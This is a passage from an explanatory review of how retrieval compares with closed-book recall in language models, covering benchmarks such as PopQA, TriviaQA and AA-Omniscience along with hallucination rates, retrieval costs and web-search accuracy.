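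In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, and tested ten models on it. They took facts of 16 types from Wikidata, such as a film's director or a person's birthplace, and used a fixed template for each type to turn the facts into questions. They measured the popularity of each question's subject by its monthly Wikipedia page views. They counted an answer as correct if it contained a reference answer, which is more lenient than requiring an exact match.

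This study used davinci-003, a later version of GPT-3 than the one Brown and colleagues tested. The model answered 35% of the questions closed-book, with no solved examples in the prompt. A 20-billion-parameter model from the GPT-Neo family scored 25% with 15 examples.

On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, GPT-3 scored 19%, only three or four points more than a much smaller model with 6 billion parameters, which scored 15% or 16% (the paper gives both figures). Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, since a model can often guess a person's country from their name, or say "red" when asked for a colour.

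Mallen and colleagues concluded that making models larger mainly helps them memorise popular facts, and they did not expect a model of any practical size to memorise many rare ones. Later evidence counts against that prediction. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Gemini 3 Pro encoded nearly all of the rare facts, though it often failed to recall them directly.

In the open-book test, the prompt included one Wikipedia paragraph. Paragraphs chosen by Contriever, which compares vectors as RAG's retriever does, raised GPT-3's score by 7 points. With Contriever, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters scored higher than GPT-3 did without documents.

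The 7-point gain is the share of questions GPT-3 got right only with the paragraph, minus the substantial share it got right only without it. The table sorts the questions by whether GPT-3 was right with and without the paragraph.

| Without the paragraph | With the paragraph | Share of questions | How often the paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 24% | 83% |
| Wrong | Right | 17% | 88% |
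| Right | Wrong | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 49% | 11% |

Contriever found a paragraph containing the answer for about 42% of the questions, and on those the paragraph raised GPT-3's accuracy from about 51% to 84%. On the other 58% or so, the paragraph misled GPT-3 often enough to cut its accuracy from about 22% to 10%.

### When to look something up

Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects, and GPT-3 did as well or better without it on popular ones. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed *adaptive retrieval*, a rule that retrieves a paragraph only when the subject's page views fall below a threshold. They set a threshold for each of the 16 types of fact by choosing the value that gave the highest accuracy on a separate set of questions.

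The best version scored 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. It used Contriever for questions about less popular subjects and GenRead for the others. GenRead adds no outside information, because the model writes its own passage before answering, much like the recitation that Sun, Wang and colleagues tested. GPT-3's unaided answer and its answer with Contriever were both wrong on 49% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have scored 51%.

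The rule retrieved documents for almost every question when used with small models, because their weights store so little knowledge. With GPT-3 and BM25, it retrieved them for only 40% of the questions. Skipping the other searches shortened the prompts, which roughly halved the cost of running GPT-3 on PopQA. On EntityQuestions, where most subjects are obscure, the saving was only 15%.

The rule is harder to use outside such tests because PopQA labels the subject and type of every question, while a system answering ordinary users would have to identify them first. The rule could also skip a search for an obscure detail about a famous subject, because it is based only on the subject's page views.

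### GPT-3 with a web browser

OpenAI ran its own comparison on TriviaQA with *WebGPT*, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web through Microsoft's Bing. The model received a written description of the current page and replied with commands to search, follow a link, scroll or quote an extract. After browsing, it wrote an answer from the quoted extracts. It learned to do this from about 6,000 recordings of people using the same browser, mostly to answer questions that need a paragraph-length explanation.

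TriviaQA requires short answers, so OpenAI fine-tuned another copy of GPT-3 on 256 questions to extract a short answer from WebGPT's output. For comparison, it fine-tuned GPT-3 in the same way without that output. The table gives the exact-match scores, grouped by how much the test questions overlap with TriviaQA's training questions.

| TriviaQA questions | Without browsing | With browsing | Gain |
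|---|---|---|---|
| All | 58.7 | 69.5 | 10.8 |
| Question overlap | 75.9 | 86.3 | 10.4 |
| Answer overlap only | 61.6 | 73.2 | 11.6 |
| No overlap | 39.0 | 52.4 | 13.4 |

Browsing helped in every group, and slightly more on the questions with no overlap, which were the hardest for GPT-3 to answer from memory. OpenAI blocked trivia websites during the test, so the model could not find the quiz questions and answers there.

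Some of the gain could come from differences other than access to documents. The browsing system also learned from 143 recordings of people answering TriviaQA questions, and it used far more computation per question.

The score without browsing also provides a GPT-3 result for the open-domain version of TriviaQA, which OpenAI's original table lacked. RAG scored 56.8 on that version, about 2 points below this lightly fine-tuned GPT-3. GPT-3's lead over RAG on the hidden Wikipedia test was similar, at about 3 points.

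### Smaller models with large collections

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO, a language model that searches a database of 2 trillion tokens for passages similar to the text it is continuing. RETRO had about 7 billion parameters, one twenty-fifth as many as GPT-3, but performed about as well on the Pile, a varied collection of text used to test language models.

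Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) trained *Atlas*, a retrieval system that scored over 42% on Natural Questions after learning from 64 examples. GPT-3 had scored 29.9% with the same number in its prompt. Atlas also beat a closed-book model with 540 billion parameters by 3 points, though it was about a fiftieth of the size. This result weakens one explanation for RAG's lead over GPT-3, that RAG had trained on some 79,000 Natural Questions items, because Atlas reached a similar score with very few of them.

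RETRO's developers used their enormous database only to test text prediction, and switched to a small Wikipedia database for tasks such as question answering. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, were the first to study how a database as large as RETRO's affects such tasks. They also varied the size of the model and the amount of training text, so they could examine how best to use a fixed amount of computation.

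### Searching the training text again

Retrieved text can give a model information it has never had, make information from its training easier to use, or give it more text to process before answering. In *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, Emadi (2026) argues that studies should separate these explanations. One way to rule out the first is to retrieve only from text the model was trained on.

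In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025), Fang, Voice and colleagues trained models with five different computing budgets and then let each one search the datasets it had trained on. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, retrieval raised the score from 48.7% to 60.6% for the model with the smallest budget and from 76.3% to 81.9% for the one with the largest.

They then estimated how much more training computation each model would have needed to reach the same score without retrieval. The average was nearly five times as much, but the figure fell to 2.9 times for the largest budget. Some of the collections contained more text than the models had trained on, so the researchers repeated the test with a subset about as large as the training text. The MMLU scores hardly changed, so training had evidently left much of the value of that text unused.

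The effect was far larger on SimpleQA's obscure questions. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 1.5% alone and 74.0% with retrieved documents. Meta trained Llama on its own collection of text, so some of these documents may have been new to the model. Still, the model clearly had the skill to answer most of these questions and lacked only the facts, or access to them.

*NanoKnow* provides a closer check because its models' training text is searchable. For each Natural Questions item whose answer appeared in that text, the researchers put about 200 words of the relevant document in the prompt. An AI judge graded the answers.

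The passage multiplied accuracy by 2.4 in models with 561 million parameters, by 2.1 in those with 1.9 billion and by 1.9 in those with 2.2 billion. *NanoKnow* concludes that smaller models benefit more from documents. But the smallest models gained only about 1 percentage point, because they could hardly do the task, while the two larger sizes gained about 26 and 25 points. The relative benefit shrinks mainly because larger models have higher closed-book scores. Even with the answer in the prompt, the 2.2-billion-parameter models were right only about 52% of the time.

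### Dividing text between the weights and a store

If a developer has a fixed amount of text, some of it can go into training and some into a store for later searches. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, studied this choice by training models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. They gave the models stores of up to 20 billion tokens, usually of text held back from training. They summarised the results with an extension of the scaling laws described earlier:

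L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C · N^−δ · (D/10N)^−ζ · log(1 + ηR)

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the store, all in billions. L measures how poorly the model predicts the reference answer, and P is the value of L without documents. The rest of the formula is the improvement from retrieval. The researchers estimated C, δ, ζ and η separately for each question set. On Natural Questions, δ is about 0.6, so with the same number of training tokens per parameter, a model ten times as large gets about a quarter (10^−0.6) of the improvement that the smaller model gets from the same store.

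A fairly small store, with one token per model parameter, typically gave models 91% of the largest improvement seen at any store size. In models with at least 728 million parameters, stores made from the models' own training text gave 72% to 92% of the improvement that new text gave. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding that much of the benefit does not come from new information.

Whether text is more useful as training data or in the store depends on how much training the model has already had. Below about five training tokens per parameter, adding text to the training set generally helped more. Above that, a token in the store could replace several training tokens. GPT-3 had 1.7 training tokens per parameter, so by this rule it would have gained more from further training than from the same amount of text in a store. But GPT-3 is almost 60 times larger than the biggest model in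 the study, and the rule compares amounts of text rather than costs.

When Singh and colleagues instead counted correct answers on multiple-choice tests, the pattern reversed, and larger models with more training gained more from retrieval. On Natural Questions, these small models' exact-match scores hardly changed, so the researchers could not fit a formula to them. The study therefore does not show whether retrieval would add more correct answers for large or small models on GPT-3's question sets.

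### Training models to store fewer facts

A model that will always have documents may not need to memorise many facts. Zhao and colleagues tried to keep facts out of the weights from the start. They extracted facts about people and things from the training text, put them in a database, and added database lookups to the text where those facts appeared. The model was not penalised for failing to predict the values that the lookups returned, so training did little to make it memorise them and taught it to write lookups instead. A follow-up, *Co-LMLM* (2026), replaces the database's fixed record format with a more flexible index and trains the model to decide when and how to search it.

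In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced names in the training text with labels. A program gave each person, place or organisation it found a label such as PERSON184 and reused that label whenever the name recurred in a document. It left dates and numbers in place and missed roughly 13% of the names. The researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they saw the original text or the text with labels, then fine-tuned both on each test.

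The table gives the results for a pair with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens.

| Test | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, closed-book | 24.7 | 1.1 |
| SQuAD, passage supplied | 47.7 | 53.8 |
| Natural Questions, passage supplied | 23.8 | 28.0 |
| Natural Questions, passages found by BM25 | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA, passages found by BM25 | 52.8 | 63.4 |

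The knowledgeless model was very poor at answering from memory but better than the ordinary model at answering from text. When search was optional, it searched for 56% of Natural Questions items, compared with 41% for the ordinary model. It also gave fewer answers that the documents did not support.

The closed-book result is less informative than it looks because the system replaces names in the questions as well as in the training text. The model therefore cannot determine whom PERSON1 refers to, whatever its weights contain. Labels may also make it easier to answer from a passage, since copying a label is simpler than spelling out a name. Cohen and colleagues report that the trends held when they varied the use of labels at test time. Oddly, the ordinary model did better with passages from a search engine than with passages supplied directly. The two tests may score answers differently,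 so only the comparisons within each row are reliable.

*NanoKnow* seems to point the other way. Given a SQuAD passage, its 2.2-billion-parameter models were about 4 points more accurate on questions whose answers had also appeared in their training text. The paper attributes the difference to stored knowledge helping the model use the passage. But those questions may have been easier for other reasons, such as having more familiar answers. Cohen and colleagues avoided that problem by giving both models in each pair the same questions. Their largest models had only 3 billion parameters, however, and nobody has shown that a much larger model could lose its facts and keep all its other abilities.

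### The costs of each kind of memory

Emadi divides the lifetime cost of a system into the costs of building it, updating it, and answering each question. Storing facts in the weights makes the system more expensive to build and update, while using documents adds to the cost of each answer because the model has to process them again for every question.

Singh and colleagues estimated that preparing a 20-billion-token store for their 3-billion-parameter model took about 24% as much computation as training the model, and that the store needs about 4 gigabytes for its compressed index and up to 80 gigabytes for the text. For their 30-million-parameter model, preparing even a much smaller store took almost 12 times as much computation as training, because a separate 8-billion-parameter network had to convert the text into vectors.

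Each search returned five passages of 900 tokens, enough to fill the model's 4,096-token prompt. Finding and processing this text for a million questions would take about 2.2% of the computation used for training, so the total would equal that of training after about 45 million questions. A popular service would pass that number quickly, but a specialist one might never reach it.

Long prompts also slow answers down. In Mallen and colleagues' tests, adding one paragraph nearly doubled the time a 6-billion-parameter model took to respond.

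Irrelevant passages in a longer prompt can also lower accuracy. *NanoKnow* tested this with a 1.9-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions. The model scored 22.6% with no passage, 19.4% with only an irrelevant one and 49.2% with only the right one. Adding one irrelevant passage between the right one and the question lowered the score to 44.7%, and adding four lowered it to 37.8%. Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that one of them has the answer, but it also adds more irrelevant text.

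In principle, documents need not make a system worse, because a system that can recognise a bad passage can ignore it and answer from memory. Emadi argues more generally that when extra resources lower performance, the flaw is in how the particular system uses them, not in the resources themselves. But GPT-3 failed to recognise bad passages on many PopQA questions that it could answer correctly without documents.

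Documents have the clearest advantage when knowledge needs updating. In *Engram Injection*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could learn facts that change over time, such as a user's preference changing from Boston to Seattle. They stored invented facts of this kind in a small set of extra weights attached to a 3-billion-parameter model, and gave the model the current time as a set of numbers. They then asked the same question about a time before the change and a time after it, using a time interval since the fact was recorded that had not appeared in training.

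The model with the extra weights didn't answer both questions correctly for any of the 62 pairs. The original model got 59 pairs right with the full dated history in its prompt, and all 62 with only four retrieved records.

The extra weights had stored the facts well. In an earlier comparison, the model with those weights answered about 97% of simple recall questions, and its prompts averaged 6 tokens. Prompts with retrieved records averaged about 148 tokens, and those with the full history about 3,087. But the model could not reliably tell which version of a fact applied at a given time.

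This small test used invented facts and was harder than an ordinary update, in which the new answer can replace the old one. But some questions, such as who held an office in a particular year, need both versions. A model can answer them from a dated record without any change to its weights.

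## How current models do without search

DeepMind gave Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter model from 2021, and five smaller models nearly the same closed-book test that OpenAI had given GPT-3. Both companies trained every model on 300 billion tokens and put 64 solved examples in the prompt. The table pairs models of similar size and leaves out DeepMind's smallest.

| Gopher family | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | GPT-3 family | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
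|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 1.8 | 3.8 | 125 million | 1.7 | 7.0 |
| 417 million | 3.4 | 8.6 | 350 million | 4.5 | 16.3 |
| 1.4 billion | 8.1 | 18.8 | 1.3 billion | 9.7 | 32.1 |
| 7.1 billion | 16.5 | 36.1 | 6.7 billion | 17.0 | 51.6 |
| 280 billion | 28.2 | 57.2 | 175 billion | 29.9 | 71.2 |

On Natural Questions, the two families score within 2 points of each other in every row. On TriviaQA, the GPT-3 models lead by 13 to 16 points from about 1 billion parameters up. If the GPT-3 models' advantage came only from storing more facts, they should lead on both benchmarks.

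The two companies may have used different TriviaQA questions. GPT-3's 71.2 comes from the hidden Wikipedia test, whereas *Scaling Language Models* mentions only the "standard splits". RAG scored 11 points higher on the Wikipedia test than on the open-domain set. A lightly fine-tuned GPT-3 without a browser scored 58.7 on the open-domain set, close to Gopher's 57.2. If Gopher's score also comes from the open-domain set, the two models were about equally good at both kinds of question.

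Other details of the test affect the score. On Natural Questions, Gopher scored 10.1 with no examples, 20.1 with one, 24.5 with five and 28.2 with 64. A model tested with five examples could therefore score several points below GPT-3 even if it stored as many facts. DeepMind's program also cut each answer at the first comma, so "July 4, 1960" would become "July 4" and fail to match a reference that gives the full date.

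### Has a closed-book model matched RAG?

In 2022, a closed-book model with 540 billion parameters scored about 39 by exact match on Natural Questions, judging by the 3 points separating it from the higher-scoring Atlas. That was about 5 points below RAG's 44.5. Extrapolating GPT-3's gain per doubling of parameters to a model of that size gives only about 34, so something besides the number of parameters probably helped.

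Some closed-book scores are higher than RAG's 44.5, but the scoring was more lenient. Yang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to recall facts better, and it then scored 46.4 with an AI model grading the answers. RAG might score about 58 if graded the same way, by the earlier estimate.

InstructGPT scored 75.8 under human marking on 301 questions, well above even that. So closed-book models had probably overtaken the RAG of 2020 by 2023, though exact-match scores didn't show it. Retrieval systems have also improved since 2020, so this does not mean documents had stopped being useful.

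### Harder questions

Natural Questions and TriviaQA have become less useful for comparing the best models. They contain flawed reference answers, and many of their questions are about well-documented facts. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 have encoded nearly all the Wikipedia facts that researchers tested. Exact-match scoring also gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

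Researchers therefore began testing models on more obscure facts, such as those in SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified. Even with reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only about 28% on SimpleQA Verified.

When Li had GPT-5 write questions at set levels of difficulty, about 82% fell in the easiest two of seven levels, regardless of the level requested. A model cannot reliably write a question about a fact it does not know, so Li started from databases for the harder levels. At the hardest level, even a public model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

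Li also informally tests each new model by asking it about Hackergame, a yearly hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly identified Hackergame as a real contest but gave made-up names for its challenges. In February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones. By April 2026, three models from different companies could name challenges from several years. The later models may be larger, or their training text may have included more pages about the contest.

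### AA-Omniscience

A newer test, *AA-Omniscience*, covers facts that people use at work. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. A language model drew the questions and answers from academic and industry sources, so they could cover facts that the model could not recall.

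In October 2026, the company released version 1.1, which has 3,000 private questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already published, added new ones, and corrected ambiguous or faulty questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, models answer each question once, in their own words and without tools, so the test is closed-book.

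Some of the earlier questions were published, so models could have learned the answers in training. If they had, they should have scored higher on those questions than on the private ones. But Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that 86 models scored on average 0.2 points higher on the private questions. This suggests that leaks didn't help models in general, though the average could hide a leak that helped one or two of them.

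The test reports three numbers:

accuracy = correct / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly. The rest are questions it answered partially or not at all. The rate is a reasonable but inexact measure of guessing, because a model can also be confidently wrong after learning a false statement in training.

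The net score changes whether a model should guess. If the model has probability p of being right, answering adds p to its expected number of correct answers and 1 − p to its expected number of wrong ones. The expected gain is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive only if p is above 0.5. Under exact match, answering raises the expected score even if the chance of being right is only 5%.

### Knowing and guessing

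Larger models were not automatically better at recognising gaps in their own knowledge. DeepMind tested whether Gopher could sort claims into those supported by Wikipedia, those refuted by it and those it does not settle, without being shown any evidence. Gopher could tell supported claims from refuted ones 78% of the time, and accuracy on this task improved with model size. But beyond 1 billion parameters, larger models were no better at telling refuted claims from unsettled ones.

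Current models vary widely in how often they guess. The table combines published results for four of them on version 1.1. The "wrong" column gives the share of all questions that the model answered incorrectly, calculated from the other published numbers. The next column gives the remaining questions, which the model declined or answered only in part.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
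|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

The figures for the two Gemini models and Opus's 50% hallucination rate come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). That page does not give Opus's accuracy, but a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50% imply that it is about 65%. Fable's hallucination rate is likewise calculated from its accuracy and net score. Rounding causes small mismatches between the columns.

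Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers of the four and also the most wrong ones. Argon, from Google, has the same net score as Fable although its accuracy is 20 points lower, because it was wrong on only about one question in 50. Which is more useful depends on how much harm an error would do. A person who checks every answer might prefer Fable, but someone who relies on the answers unchecked would be much safer with Argon.

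In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59%, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked it second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions Astra failed to answer correctly, not among all questions. If its accuracy were 70%, for example, it would have given wrong answers to 59% of the other 30%, or about 18% of all questions.

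A pair of older Google models shows how much accuracy alone can leave out. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 56% and a net score of 16, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, an accuracy of 55% and a net score of 33. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. For 1,000 questions, the results would be:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial |
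|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 560 | 400 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 550 | 220 | 230 |

The older model would score slightly higher on a test like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3, but the newer model gave 180 fewer wrong answers and only 10 fewer correct ones. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy of 58% is barely above Gemini 3 Pro's, though its questions were harder. Its share of wrong answers, however, is about 5% instead of 40%. Much of the rise in Google's net score since Gemini 3 Pro therefore came from declining to guess.

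OpenAI's models have changed in the same direction, but by less. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Declining many questions it could have answered correctly should have lowered the newer model's accuracy, unless it also knew more facts than the older one.

### Knowledge behind a refusal

Declining to answer makes a model's knowledge harder to measure. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported an accuracy of 50% for Argon, 5 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13 below GPT-6 Astra. Argon's hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly, was 15%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 7.5% of all questions and did not fully answer another 42.5%.

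If Argon had guessed on that 42.5% and been right on one in eight, it would have matched Gemini 3.1 Pro. To match GPT-6 Astra, it would have needed about three in ten. A model could easily get one in eight right on questions it half remembers, so Argon's lower accuracy than Gemini 3.1 Pro is not good evidence that it stores fewer facts. The gap with GPT-6 Astra is harder to explain this way, though GPT-6 Astra's accuracy also includes some lucky guesses.

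Li found that refusing questions can lower the measured accuracy of some closed models by tens of percentage points, and therefore treats the size estimates for those models as lower limits. A fairer comparison would require every model to give its best guess and the probability that it is right. Testers could then compare accuracy on all the questions and separately check whether the probabilities were reliable.

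The questions also affect the rates. Between the two versions of AA-Omniscience, Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's went from 51% to 50%. One possible reason is that the company corrected faulty questions. A model that seldom guesses gives few wrong answers, so correct answers marked wrong because of a faulty reference answer can make up a large share of its recorded errors. They would matter less for a model that gets hundreds of questions wrong. This explanation is only a guess, because the new version also contains different questions.

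### Why the scores say little about storage

GPT-3's scores were informative because OpenAI published the number of parameters and amount of training text for eight versions of the model. The companies behind the four leading models in the table have not published the models' sizes. Artificial Analysis can plot accuracy against size only for models with public weights.

Fable's 20-point lead over Argon could come from a larger network, more training text on law or medicine, or training that made stored facts easier to recall. Fable also guesses much more often. The scores don't show which of these explanations apply. Estimating the models' sizes from how many obscure facts they recall would not help, because the estimate assumes that recall reflects size.

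Artificial Analysis lists the results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 with a "fallback", which suggests that a second model may have answered some questions. The models also reasoned before answering, often at their highest setting, whereas GPT-3 had to answer immediately. With 3,000 questions, an accuracy of about 65% has a margin of error of 1.7 points, so the difference between Fable and Opus is only a little larger than chance could produce.

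Some models can now answer about two-thirds of a set of difficult professional questions without looking anything up. The difference between that 68% score and GPT-3's 29.9% on Natural Questions doesn't measure growth in stored knowledge, because the two tests use different questions and scoring, and the newer one leaves out questions that most models found easy.

### The same companies' models with a search tool

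People who use these models usually have search available, so the models again have to find the right document. In February 2026, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and the cloud company Together AI tested how well models do this, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*. For two weeks, they gave six models with web search 150 new questions a day, each with five possible answers, based on that day's BBC News reports in six languages.

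| Model with web search | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% |

The reports appeared after the models were trained, so the weights could not contain most of the answers. A model without search would be right 20% of the time if it picked at random, and somewhat more often if it could rule out implausible options. The difference between that and 90% or more is a rough estimate of what search adds for new facts. The study did not measure this difference directly, since every model in it had search, whereas no model taking AA-Omniscience did.

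Fang and colleagues measured how much documents help a model answer questions about established facts. Giving documents to Llama 3.1 raised its SimpleQA score from 1.5% to 74.0%. The leading models of 2026 are newer and much larger, and they probably have less to gain because they already answer many more such questions from memory.

The news scores may also overstate the models' ability. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and also scored highest, perhaps partly because its own wording was easier for it to process. The five answer options helped every model, and accuracy fell by 11 to 22 points when the researchers removed them.

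Search problems caused most of the models' wrong answers to the original questions. The researchers had three AI models classify the errors and took the majority verdict. One of the three, Gemini 3 Pro, was also among the six models tested. In 38.8% of the errors, the model being tested had failed to retrieve a useful source. In another 32.7%, it had found a source on the right subject whose details differed from those in the BBC report. Together these make up 71.5% of the errors, so misreading a good source could explain at most 28.5%.

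The errors in the second group are less clearly retrieval failures. Two news outlets can report different casualty numbers on the same day, and the reference answer comes from only one report, so a model that gives the other outlet's number may not be wrong. Natural Questions similarly bases each reference answer on a single Wikipedia page. Excluding the second group, retrieval failures account for well under half of the errors, though they are still the most common kind.

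All six models did worst in Hindi, averaging 79.3%, and often cited English pages when answering Hindi questions. A search tool can retrieve only what its index covers and ranks highly, and using a larger model to read the results would not fix that.

Search did not reliably help the models notice when a question was faulty. The researchers changed some questions to include a false detail, such as the wrong person or date, and added a sixth option saying there was not enough information to answer. Grok 4 scored 70% on these questions, at least 15 points more than any other model. GPT-5 scored 19%, compared with about 17% for random guessing.
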